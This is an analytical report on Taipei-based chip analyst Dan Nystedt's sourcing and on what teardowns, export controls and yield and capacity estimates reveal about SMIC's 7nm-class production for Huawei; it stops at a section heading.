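# Dan Nystedt on SMIC, Huawei and China's Advanced AI Chips

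## Who Dan Nystedt is and how his posts on Chinese chips are sourced

Dan Nystedt is a technology analyst in Taipei who posts about the semiconductor industry on X as @dnystedt. He is vice president of research at TriOrient Investments, a private investor active in Asian markets since 2010, and used to be a journalist. He reads Chinese and passes on in English what newspapers and companies in the region publish. The Chinese companies most relevant to this report are Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Huawei. SMIC is China's most advanced maker of logic chips, which compute rather than store data. Huawei designs phone processors and AI chips and relies on SMIC to manufacture them.

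Since 2019 the US government has tried to keep SMIC and Huawei out of advanced chipmaking, and analysts disagree about how well this has worked. Neither company publishes much about its most advanced chips, so outsiders rely on teardowns, leaks, estimates and people like Nystedt who relay what the local press has found. Much of what appears under his name is other people's reporting, which readers have to separate from his own views.

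### His job and his interests

insideHPC's *@HPCpodcast*, a programme on supercomputing that had him as a guest in November 2025, introduces him as a former journalist, fluent in Chinese and resident in Taiwan. The trade site IT World Canada ran technology stories in the mid-2000s under the byline Dan Nystedt. One was about seven men whom South Korean police arrested on suspicion of stealing memory-chip technology from Hynix for use in a factory in China. This is probably the same person (the name and the beat match), though the site does not connect the byline to TriOrient.

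Because of his language and location, Nystedt can often post a figure or a story before an English-language outlet picks it up. Taiwan's press follows the island's chip companies and their suppliers closely, and companies listed there publish their revenue every month. Like nearly everyone outside SMIC, he depends on other people's reports for what happens inside its factories.

Nystedt also works for TriOrient Investments. In *Meet Chris Cottorone of TriOrient Investments*, Bergström (2025) interviewed the firm's president, who describes it as a single-family office, which manages one family's money. Cottorone puts preserving capital ahead of aggressive profit and favours stable, low-risk investments in Taiwan. He names no holdings, but chip companies make up so much of Taiwan's stock market that a firm investing there would find it hard to avoid them. Anyone who owns their shares gains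 when investors believe that Chinese rivals are far behind. There is no evidence that this has biased any of Nystedt's posts, but it is a reason to check the sourcing a little more carefully when a post presents Taiwan's position favourably.

Broadcasters treat him more as a general guide to the Asian chip industry than as a specialist on SMIC. The podcast's hosts say they asked him about East-West tensions and the Taiwanese view of them, rivalry in chip manufacturing and AI, the global supply chain, and China's dominance in rare earths, but their list of topics doesn't give his opinions. He was also a guest on TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan's Chips Beyond 2nm*, a television programme partly about Chinese competition in older types of chip.

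### Relayed reports, summaries and inferences

His posts on Chinese chips come in three kinds, and they deserve different amounts of trust:

- A report passed on. The facts come from a newspaper, a company or a government, and Nystedt often marks them "media report". He has chosen the story and perhaps translated it, but the claim is as good as the original reporting. Passing it on doesn't mean he agrees with it.
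- A summary of another analyst's work. Here the numbers are usually estimates, and they rest on that analyst's assumptions. A short post has little room for the assumptions, so the original is worth finding before anyone uses the number.
- His own inference. He connects facts or suggests a motive, and no outside source stands behind the connection. The signs are a missing attribution and a hedge such as "may" or "could".

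A case from May 2025 shows two of these side by side. Nystedt relayed the news that the US was limiting sales of chip design software to China, and then suggested that the limits might be an answer to China's controls on rare earths. (Engineers use this software, known as electronic design automation or EDA, to lay out a chip's circuits and test them before manufacture. Rare earths are a group of metals used in phones, batteries and much else, and China dominates the supply.)

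Nystedt relayed the news about the limits, and readers can check it without relying on his post. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) traced it to company filings. Cadence, a large EDA supplier, disclosed a letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The letter required Cadence to have a licence to supply certain design software and technology if a party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. Synopsys, another supplier, disclosed a similar letter.

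The suggestion about rare earths is Nystedt's own. BIS gave Cadence a different reason, an unacceptable risk that the software would end up in military use. At the time, Nystedt's suggestion rested only on his judgement about how Washington and Beijing bargain.

Later events supported his inference. The Commerce Department dropped the limits on 2 July 2025. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes them as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare earth exports, which the US thought broke the spirit of a trade agreement reached in Geneva. Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China*, citing Bloomberg, reports that China was easing its rare earth controls in exchange, and Schnitger Corporation's *US Chip EDA sales can resume in China* (2025) also links the reversal to Chinese concessions on rare earths. Only Trivium directly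 addresses why the US imposed the limits in May. Officials could have imposed them for military reasons and later found them useful to trade away in July. His inference was still probably right, but it is a single case about diplomacy and is weak evidence of how well he would judge a factory's yield.

His posts survive partly in copies that other people made, which makes it harder to separate his own remarks from the news he relays. A copy can lose the link to the original article, or keep the news and drop the remark that followed. In the May 2025 case, dropping the remark would delete the only part that was Nystedt's own. A gap in the surviving posts also does not prove that he was silent on a subject. These limits also apply to his April 2025 thread on Huawei and his October 2025 post on chipmaking equipment.

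### Foundries, nodes and lithography

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, used to have its chips made by TSMC and now relies mainly on SMIC. A foundry builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies, each carrying one complete circuit. Some dies are faulty, and the share that is usable is called the yield.

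A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, such as 14nm or the later 7nm and 5nm. The number once corresponded to a length on the chip. It no longer measures any one feature, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area. A "7nm-class" process is comparable in feature size and density to the processes that leading foundries sold as 7nm. SMIC calls its processes beyond 14nm N+1, N+2 and N+3.

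What separates SMIC from TSMC is above all the machine that prints the pattern. Lithography machines shine light through a patterned plate, the photomask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5nm. The finest repeating lines that one exposure can print follow from a standard formula:

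half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use immersion, which means putting water between the lens and the wafer. This raises NA to 1.35 and gives a half-pitch limit of about 36nm. Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and a theoretical limit of about 10nm. The densest metal lines in a leading 7nm process have a half-pitch of around 20nm, which is well above the EUV limit but too small for a single DUV exposure.

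A foundry without EUV can still make 7nm-class chips by multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer through several printing or etching steps. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, points out that TSMC had 7nm chips in mass production by 2018 without EUV. According to CSIS, EUV improves reliability, speed and scale, and therefore lowers cost. Even if SMIC can make a 7nm-class chip without it, SMIC may not be able to make millions of them at a bearable price.

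Nystedt discussed this trade-off in an interview published in January 2023 by JW Insights (爱集微), a site that covers the Chinese chip industry, in its series *集微访谈*. The site printed his English answers below the translation. Asked about yield at TSMC and Samsung, he said that a key to improving it is reducing defects, and that foundries also work on throughput, the speed at which wafers move through production. He said a high-end chip takes 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and throughput depends on cutting the number of steps per wafer. His main example was the pellicle, a membrane that shields the photomask in an EUV machine, which isn't relevant to a foundry without EUV machines. His remark about steps does apply to SMIC, since multi-patterning adds steps, but he doesn't make that connection in the interview, which contains nothing directly about SMIC or Huawei.

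Two of his other answers in the interview have some relevance to China. Responding to a question that named China, the US, Japan and the EU, he said he expected a glut if every country built its own chip production. He also said a shortage had emptied the market for second-hand chipmaking machines, so makers of older types of chip had to buy new equipment at higher prices. He called his forecast that the industry's downturn would last through 2023 "our view", which makes it TriOrient's position as well as his, and told the interviewer to ask again in June.

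### Export controls on Huawei and SMIC since 2019

The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which meant exporters needed a licence to send it US goods or technology. The department's stated reason was that Huawei had sold technology to Iran in violation of sanctions and then obstructed the investigation. According to CSIS, the listing did much less than Washington wanted, because it often didn't cover chips that US companies made abroad. Huawei could also still design its own chips and have foreign foundries make them.

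In May 2020 the department closed part of that gap with a version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology. The rule covered only chips that Huawei and HiSilicon had designed, so Huawei stockpiled other companies' chips. In August the department widened the rule to all chips made with US technology. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. It sold 240 million phones in 2019 and, in early plans for 2023, hoped to sell 30 million.

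SMIC joined the Entity List in December 2020, but the terms were weak. The Commerce Department would by default refuse licences for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10nm and below. Hardly any equipment fits that description, because the tools used for those nodes are largely also used for older ones, with an overlap sometimes above 90%, according to CSIS's industry sources. Reuters found that between November 2020 and April 2021 the department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for sales to SMIC. Refusals became routine for SMIC's most advanced factories only after August 2021. EUV was the only technology the listing definitely blocked, and even that depended on the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of complete EUV machines. The Trump administration had reportedly reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government in early 2020, when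 ASML was about to ship.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration expanded its restrictions from listed companies to all of China. TechCentral reported at the time that US suppliers needed a licence to provide Chinese chipmakers with equipment for logic chips under 16nm. The rules also covered spare parts, software updates, maintenance and expert advice, and CSIS interprets the aim as pushing China's existing factories back to a level before 14nm. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone with a 7nm-class processor from SMIC.

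More rules followed on 17 October 2023. One of their apparent aims, according to Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) in *All In*, was to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips on older immersion DUV machines. By then Chinese factories had been buying machines for a year. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* finds that between early 2022 and early 2024, ASML's average price for machines other than EUV rose by roughly 20% worldwide, while the average price of the lithography systems China imported rose by more than 200%. China was buying more advanced machines, as inflation can't explain a gap that size, and Rhodium attributes this largely to stockpiling through loopholes.

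MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China's continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors* reports that late in 2024 the US asked TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7nm or below to any Chinese customer, after a TSMC chip turned up in a Huawei product. The US rules of 2 December 2024 then added 140 companies to the Entity List and set tougher terms for sixteen organisations close to Huawei, including SMIC subsidiaries. They also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. Rhodium interpreted the US approach as a bet that Chinese yields would fall to critically low levels without foreign engineers and parts to keep the machines running. Another provision dealt with the "wafer bridge", a physical link between a factory allowed to buy foreign tools for older chips and a neighbouring factory that makes advanced ones.

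In 2025 the US began using its export controls to bargain. Its limits on chip design software lasted from late May to 2 July. They mattered less to Huawei than to other Chinese designers because US suppliers had been unable to renew Huawei's licences since 2020. CSIS's sources thought Huawei had most likely designed the Mate 60 chip on pirated software. In December the US decided to allow exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Neither reversal gave SMIC any new lithography machines. In *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push*, Oxford Economics expects China to keep pursuing self-sufficiency despite the H200 exports.

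## What the Mate 60 chip showed about SMIC's 7nm-class process

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro uses the Kirin 9000S processor. Nystedt has no traceable posts about the phone, the chip or SMIC's process. The best evidence comes from laboratories that took Huawei's chips apart.

### The teardown of the Kirin 9000S

TechInsights, a company in Ottawa that reverse-engineers chips, had a Mate 60 Pro less than a week after the phone went on sale in China. Its analysts stripped the epoxy off the processor to expose the die. TechInsights' vice chair, Hutcheson, says in *Huawei Strikes Back* that some features on the die had the "fingerprints" of SMIC's manufacturing. The company's public summaries don't name those features, so outsiders have to take the attribution partly on trust. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that competes with TechInsights and openly criticises it, also gives SMIC as the maker, which supports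 the attribution.

The analysts identified the process by measuring the die. In early results, its critical dimensions fell between those of SMIC's 14nm process and those of a 5nm process. They then measured the pitch (the distance from one feature to the next) of the lowest metal wires, the gates that switch transistors on and off, and the fins, which are thin ridges of silicon that carry the transistors' current. From these measurements, they concluded that the chip had 7nm features. Its standard cells, the small blocks of transistors from which designers assemble logic, were also shorter and smaller than those in N+1, SMIC's earlier 7nm-class process. Hutcheson gives this as the reason for calling the process N+2.

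The die measured 107 mm², 2% more than the 105 mm² of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei at 5nm. A 5nm process fits many more transistors into the same area than a 7nm-class process does, so Huawei had to design the Mate 60 chip with fewer.

SMIC's progress was less sudden than the reaction to the phone implied. In July 2022, TechInsights had found the N+1 process in a MinerVa Bitcoin mining chip. It grouped N+1 with 7nm processes because of the height and width of its standard cells, though its gate, fin and metal pitches were looser than those of rival processes. Clarke objected at the time, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, that the public documents omitted the pitch of the M1 metal layer, a key parameter. TechInsights estimated that SMIC took two years to go from 14nm to 7nm, compared with three for TSMC (from 16nm) and five for Samsung.

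The mining chip was still a weak test of what SMIC could do. TechInsights considered it less sensitive to manufacturing variations, partly because production quantities were small. A phone processor also needs SRAM, fast memory built into the same die. The Kirin 9000S was the first full commercial system-on-chip, including SRAM, that TechInsights had found made with a Chinese process this advanced.

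### What makes a process 7nm-class

A more exact definition needs measurements. The gate pitch and the height of a standard cell largely determine how much area a circuit takes up. Engineers combine them into a theoretical density, using two common circuits, a NAND gate and a scan flip-flop:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

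Real chips have a different mix of circuits, so the result is useful for comparing processes but unreliable for estimating how many transistors a particular die has.

SemiAnalysis published its own teardown of a later Huawei chip, the Kirin 9030, in June 2026. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured SMIC's N+3 and, for comparison, TSMC's N6, a refinement of its 7nm process. For the older processes, two users of a defence forum, huemens and hvpc, discuss figures from TechInsights' paid report in the thread *Chinese semiconductor industry*. A forum is not an ideal source, but the shrinkage Ahmad and Wagner report between N+2 and N+3 implies the same N+2 dimensions.

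| Process | Fin pitch (nm) | Gate pitch (nm) | M2 metal pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density (million transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+1 | 37 | 63 | 44 | 264 | 89 |
| SMIC N+2 | 33 | 63 | 42 | 252 | about 93 (estimate) |
| TSMC N7 | 30 | 57 | 40 | 240 | 96.5 |
| TSMC N6 | 34 | 57 | about 40 | 240 | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 30–32 | 57 | 40 | 228 | 113.4 |
| TSMC N5 | 25 | 50 | 30 | 180 | 138.2 |

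The N+2 density is an estimate from the other columns. Gate pitch multiplied by cell height is 22% larger for N+2 than for N+3, which puts N+2's density near 93 million. The forum thread's guess of a little under 104 million is hard to reconcile with its own dimensions, which make N+2's cells only about 5% smaller than N+1's.

So a reasonable definition of "7nm-class" is a gate pitch of roughly 57 to 63nm, an M2 pitch of 40 to 44nm and a density of about 90 to 115 million transistors per mm². N+2 fits this definition comfortably and is close to TSMC's N7, while TSMC's 5nm process is well outside the range. At these theoretical densities, the Kirin 9000S has room for very roughly a third fewer transistors than the Kirin 9000.

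### How SMIC prints such features without EUV

The best DUV machines have a half-pitch limit of about 36nm, so a single exposure can't print lines at a pitch below about 71nm. Factories usually stay a little above that limit. The first of N+3's medium-sized wiring layers have pitches of 80 to 82nm, which is about the smallest practical pitch for a single DUV exposure. N+2's M2 wires have a pitch of 42nm, which is much too small for one exposure.

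Chipmakers usually get around this with self-aligned double patterning. The lithography machine prints lines at a pitch it can manage. Other machines coat the lines with a thin film, etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and then remove the lines. Each original line leaves two thin walls, called spacers, so the pitch is half what the machine printed. Quadruple patterning repeats the procedure with the spacers as the starting lines, which reduces the pitch to a quarter. In theory, the smallest pitch is about 36nm with double patterning and 18nm with quadruple.

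N+2's metal layers have pitches of around 40nm and up, so they can be made with double patterning. Its 33nm fin pitch is too small for that and almost certainly required quadruple patterning. In Ahmad and Wagner's reconstruction of N+3, SMIC apparently prints lines 128nm apart and divides that distance by four to get fins 32nm apart. N+3's tightest metal layer has a pitch of 32.5nm and also needs quadruple patterning, while TSMC can make the equivalent layer of N6 with double patterning.

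Making 7nm chips without EUV was not new in 2023. Intel and TSMC had already done it, according to James in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. James blames the attention given to the EUV ban for the belief that it was impossible. The resolution formula also permits nodes just below 7nm without EUV. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, from January 2023, calculates that quadruple patterning could produce the 28nm metal pitch of TSMC's 5nm process with the process factor k₁ at 0.39, well above its limit of 0.25. The difficulty is that the extra steps take time, complicate alignment and increase defects.

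Every round of patterning adds coating, etching and cleaning, so each wafer takes longer and occupies more machines. James expects longer production times and probably lower yields than with EUV.

Alignment also gets harder. The technique is called self-aligned because the spacers line up with the printed lines by themselves, but the factory still has to cut the lines into separate wires with further exposures and connect them to the layers above and below. ASML's best DUV machine of 2022 could place one layer on another to within 1.5nm, which is about a tenth of the half-pitch of N+3's tightest wires. Small errors in the original lines or in the film also carry over into the finished pattern. In N+3, Ahmad and Wagner found wires whose widths alternated between about 21.5 and 24nm.

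Defects add up across steps. If 100 added steps each ruined one die in a thousand (an invented figure), they would ruin almost 10% of the dies.

*China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, another SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), estimates that doing without EUV in a 5nm process would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography was about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by somewhat under 20%. This doesn't count the dies lost to lower yield, which could easily matter more.

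### Chips that test the label

Soon after the teardown, the head of a research firm argued that the Kirin 9000S was really a 14nm chip and that SMIC had used special techniques to make an older process perform like 7nm (Sohail, *Kirin 9000S Was Made On Older 14nm Process, Says Research Firm Executive*). If "14nm" refers to the kind of machine, the claim is partly right, because SMIC did use DUV machines and extra patterning steps. But the Kirin 9000S is a 7nm-class chip by its measured dimensions, since SMIC's N+2 process has a minimum metal pitch of about 40nm, compared with 64nm for TSMC's 16nm process.

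The Kirin 9006C, used in a Huawei laptop, was a 5nm chip, which led to rumours that SMIC had reached 5nm. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC had made the chip in 2020, and suggests that Huawei was using up its stockpile. An advanced chip in a new Huawei product therefore isn't by itself evidence of what SMIC can make.

Reports in China described the Kirin X90, used in the MateBook Fold laptop of May 2025, as SMIC's first 5nm chip. Huawei disclosed no node, although people often say it announced the chip as 5nm. TechInsights reported in *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) that the chip was made with the same N+2 process as the one in the Mate 60 Pro almost two years earlier, and inferred that SMIC probably could not yet produce a 5nm equivalent at scale.

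At that point TechInsights was still using "N+3" and "5nm" interchangeably, but it stopped once it had an N+3 chip to measure. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published that December, identifies the process in the Kirin 9030 of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max and calls it a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, significantly short of commercial 5nm. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that the transistors had barely changed since N+2. SemiAnalysis, however, measured a 9.5% reduction in both gate pitch and cell height. Together these shrank cells by about 18%, a substantial improvement within the 7nm class.

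N+3 also shows that a single dimension can be misleading. Its tightest metal pitch, 32.5nm, is smaller than the 36nm in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use Intel's far newer 18A process. Yet N+3's density is 38% lower than that of 18A's high-density cells, because the 32.5nm wires only make connections inside a cell and density depends on the area of the whole cell. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* explains that Intel delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front, so they can be further apart. 18A supports a 32nm pitch, but Intel chose not to use it in Panther Lake.

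TSMC's N6 is a fairer comparison, and SMIC's N+3 is about 5% denser even though TSMC uses EUV for N6. Both have a 57nm gate pitch, so the whole advantage comes from N+3's shorter cells. SMIC shortened them partly by placing the gate's electrical contact above the active part of the transistor instead of beside it, which makes manufacturing harder.

Some people in the Chinese industry would rather not judge processes by their dimensions. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, says that Chinese logic chips now perform at 7nm and 5nm levels and that performance matters more than the label, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026). Performance is a fair standard for a buyer, but the Kirin 9030 doesn't do very well by it. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core was 20% faster at integer calculations than Huawei's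 fastest core, while drawing 1 watt compared with the Huawei core's 4.5. Some of that gap is due to Huawei's core design, so performance is a poor way to work out what SMIC's process can do.

### From a working chip to "the controls failed"

Patel and colleagues argued against the export controls in September 2023, two weeks after the Mate 60 launch. The controls were meant to stop China from making advanced logic chips, but SMIC was now making one with a density similar to that of TSMC's first 7nm process. ASML could still legally sell SMIC the NXT:1980i, the type of lithography machine TSMC had used for that process. Most of the other machines needed for 7nm are also useful for 28nm, and Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC was buying them for 28nm production but using them for 7nm. They expected a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026 if nothing changed.

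The argument is strong against the view that blocking EUV would stop SMIC at 14nm. It is weaker as an assessment of the October 2022 rules, because TechInsights had found the MinerVa chip three months before they came out, so SMIC already knew how to make 7nm-class chips. The rules could still have forced its factories back to older processes or limited their growth, and the Mate 60 is good evidence that they didn't force SMIC back from 7nm.

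SMIC made at least two later Huawei processors on N+2, the process it used for the Mate 60 chip, so that chip was not a one-off, as some had suggested it might be. Fortune (2024) reported that TechInsights had found the first, the Kirin 9010, in Huawei's Pura 70 phone in April 2024, and the Kirin 9020 came later. The usual objection is broader, that a working chip shows capability but is weak evidence of volume or cost. High cost isn't decisive, though, since, as James notes, the Chinese government could decide to ignore profit for chips that it considers important to national security.

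Doubts about SMIC's production volume are harder to dismiss. Patel and colleagues believed that SMIC's yield was good, based on remarks from sources in China, clean-looking images of the transistors and the small differences between individual phones. They admitted that none of this evidence was conclusive. Analysts can measure a chip's dimensions very precisely from a few phones, but they can't tell from those phones how many faulty dies SMIC threw away.

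They expected SMIC's 5nm process, N+3, to exceed 130 million transistors per mm². It arrived on time, in late 2025, but reached only 113.4 million. In 2026, Ahmad, who co-wrote both reports, and Wagner concluded that the controls had made advanced chipmaking more expensive and complex but had not stopped its progress. This seems about right, although they also report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong can make the processes work, restrictions aimed at SMIC alone will matter less.

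## How yield and factory capacity limit SMIC's output

SMIC can make 7nm-class chips, but how many it can deliver depends on how many wafers its factories process and how many of the dies on each wafer work:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Nystedt does not appear to have published his own estimate of SMIC's yield or capacity, but he has twice summarised related work by others. His April 2025 thread on Huawei drew on a SemiAnalysis report that includes a capacity estimate. In October 2025 he summarised a US congressional report on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and got one of its main figures wrong. The other evidence comes from banks, newspapers and research firms, whose numbers often differ by a factor of two or more.

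### Why large dies fail more often

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal flaws land on the wafer at random. If a process leaves D flaws per cm² on average, a die with an area of A cm² has A·D flaws on average, and the chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−A·D)

Y is the yield and D is the defect density. Yield falls exponentially with die area, so a factory with a high yield on small dies can have a low yield on large ones.

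Huawei needs both small and large dies. The Kirin 9000S phone processor has a 107 mm² die. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, according to the research group Epoch AI. The older 910B has one such die. The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship AI chip for 2026, has two of about 400 mm² each.

If 40% of the 665 mm² Ascend dies work, then exp(−6.65 × D) = 0.4, so the defect density D is about 0.14 per cm². At that density, 86% of the Kirin phone dies and 58% of the 400 mm² dies would work. If instead 65% of the Kirin dies work, D is 0.40 per cm² and only 7% of the Ascend dies would work.

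| Assumption | D (per cm²) | 107 mm² die | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of large Ascend dies work | 0.24 | 77% | 38% | 20% |
| 30% of large Ascend dies work | 0.18 | 82% | 48% | 30% |
| 40% of large Ascend dies work | 0.14 | 86% | 58% | 40% |
| 65% of Kirin dies work | 0.40 | 65% | 20% | 7% |

The model somewhat underestimates yield on large dies. Real flaws tend to cluster, so some dies get several and more of the others have none. A common correction is Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, a 65% yield on Kirin dies implies about 16% on the large Ascend dies, still far below 40%.

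Large dies also waste more of the wafer's edge. For a wafer of diameter d, a standard approximation is

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

On a 300mm wafer this gives about 80 dies of 665 mm², 143 of 400 mm² or 596 of 107 mm². With D at 0.14, about 32, 83 and 514 would work, respectively. So the wafer would hold about 54% more working silicon if Huawei divided it into 400 mm² dies instead of 665 mm² ones. (The Ascend 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which may have a different defect density.) Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei shrank the dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese AI chip companies to reach reasonable yields. But smaller dies mean joining more of them together to get the same amount of computing, and packaging can fail too.

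### The reported yields and what could reconcile them

Shortly before the Mate 60 launch in 2023, a Nomura analyst told Nikkei that SMIC's 7nm yield was believed to be about 50%, according to *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield* in Tom's Hardware.

Reported yields for the AI chips were much lower. In June 2024 the Korean outlet ChosunBiz put the yield of the Ascend 910B at around 20% after more than half a year of mass production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024). Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* cites reports from that September of 20% for the 910C but 50% for the 910B. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20% a year earlier (TrendForce, *China Advances in AI Chips*, 2025). Huawei was aiming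 for 60%, and the Ascend line had reportedly become profitable for the first time.

Later estimates didn't converge on the higher number. An analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho put SMIC's yields at about 30% in 2025, according to Saleem's article *Mizuho*. Morgan Stanley also used 30%, for the end of 2025, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that CSIS gave 20% for "fully functional" chips.

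The 65% yield in the table is the midpoint of a 60–70% range for phone chips credited to the investment bank TD Cowen. The range can't be traced to its original source, so it is best treated as an assumption. An online tipster separately claimed a 60–70% yield for a SMIC "5nm" process, but Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm Yields Between 60 and 70 Percent, Claims Tipster* reports that another leaker's source said the claim was made up.

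Some of these numbers are compatible. SemiAnalysis called SMIC's yields good in 2023 and poor in 2025, but the first judgement was about a phone chip and the second was partly about dies six times as large. A process that yields 86% on the phone chip and 40% on the larger dies would fit both descriptions. The Financial Times' figures of 20% and 40% are a year apart, and yields usually improve as a factory gains experience.

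The conflict between yields of 65% for phone chips and 40% for Ascend dies is harder to explain. If both figures are roughly right, the most likely explanation is that Huawei sells imperfect dies. An AI chip contains many identical cores, and a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a slower model. With D at 0.40, a 665 mm² die has an average of 2.7 flaws. About 7% of dies have none, 18% have one and 25% have two. If Huawei could sell every die with at most one flaw, its usable yield would be 25%, and with at most two it would be 50%, a range that includes 40%. This calculation overestimates the usable yield, because some flaws will hit circuits that the chip can't do without.

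This ambiguity affects the original 20% report too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* notes that translators disagree about the Korean phrase. It could mean that four out of five processors were unusable, or that they had defects but might still work with some cores disabled. Tom's Hardware doubted that the total yield was as low as 20%, because production would then make no financial sense. That doubt would be reasonable for an ordinary company, but it is weaker here because the Chinese government wants the chip at almost any price.

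"Yield" can also mean the share of finished packages that work. This could explain why the September 2024 figures for the 910B and 910C differ even though both chips use the same kind of die. If half the dies work and Huawei packages them in pairs without testing them first, both dies will work in only a quarter of the packages. Some packaging losses would lower that to around 20%. This explanation is speculative, and manufacturers normally test expensive dies before packaging them. Many 910C dies also reportedly came from TSMC, so a "910C yield" may not reflect SMIC's process at all.

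Some of the figures may also be wrong. They mostly come from unnamed sources and spread through sites that quote each other, so finding 20% on several sites adds little evidence that it's right. A yield of 30–40% for usable Ascend dies in 2025 seems a fair central guess, though anyone using it in a calculation should also try 20%.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the SemiAnalysis report behind Nystedt's April 2025 thread, projected that SMIC would have advanced capacity of nearly 50,000 wafers a month that year. It attributed the growth to continued access to foreign tools and weak sanctions.

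*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) gives what it calls a conservative estimate for 7nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. CSIS's industry sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 at 7nm by the end of 2025. TD Cowen is credited with a much lower figure of 20,000 wafer starts a month, but this figure, too, has no traceable original source.

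The estimates of 20,000 and 45,000 may differ partly because they measure different things. Capacity is what a factory could process with all its machines running, wafer starts are what it actually begins processing, and a target is what it aims to reach. The estimates may also refer to different dates. But *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP report that Nystedt summarised, found only "limited expansion" of China's advanced logic capacity since 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the higher estimates.

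Morgan Stanley's estimates are lower still, at 7,000 wafers a month in 2025 and at best 18,000 by 2027, but they cover only AI chips. They are about 16% of SemiAnalysis's total for 2025 and 23% for 2027, so both sets of estimates can be right.

A small share of the capacity is enough for a lot of AI chips. If SMIC assigns 5,000 wafers a month to the large Ascend die, and each wafer holds 80 dies of which 40% work, then

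5,000 × 80 × 0.4 = 160,000 good dies a month

or some 1.9 million a year. That is enough for about 960,000 Ascend 910Cs, from a ninth of SemiAnalysis's capacity estimate or a quarter of TD Cowen's. At a 7% yield, the same wafers would provide only about 336,000 dies a year. The capacity estimates differ by a little more than a factor of two, while the yields implied by the two starting points above differ by nearly six, so yield is the bigger uncertainty here.

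The same calculation can be used to check published claims. Wccftech's account of the CSIS report says that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield could produce 400,000 910Cs a month. This is consistent with 80 dies per wafer and two dies per chip, but it assumes that no wafers are used for phone chips. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies a month. That can't be right for the 665 mm² die, since 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million of them before any losses. Millions a year would be consistent with that capacity. The correction doesn't change their broader conclusion, which is that they expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, rather than SMIC's capacity, to limit Ascend production.

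### Who gets the wafers

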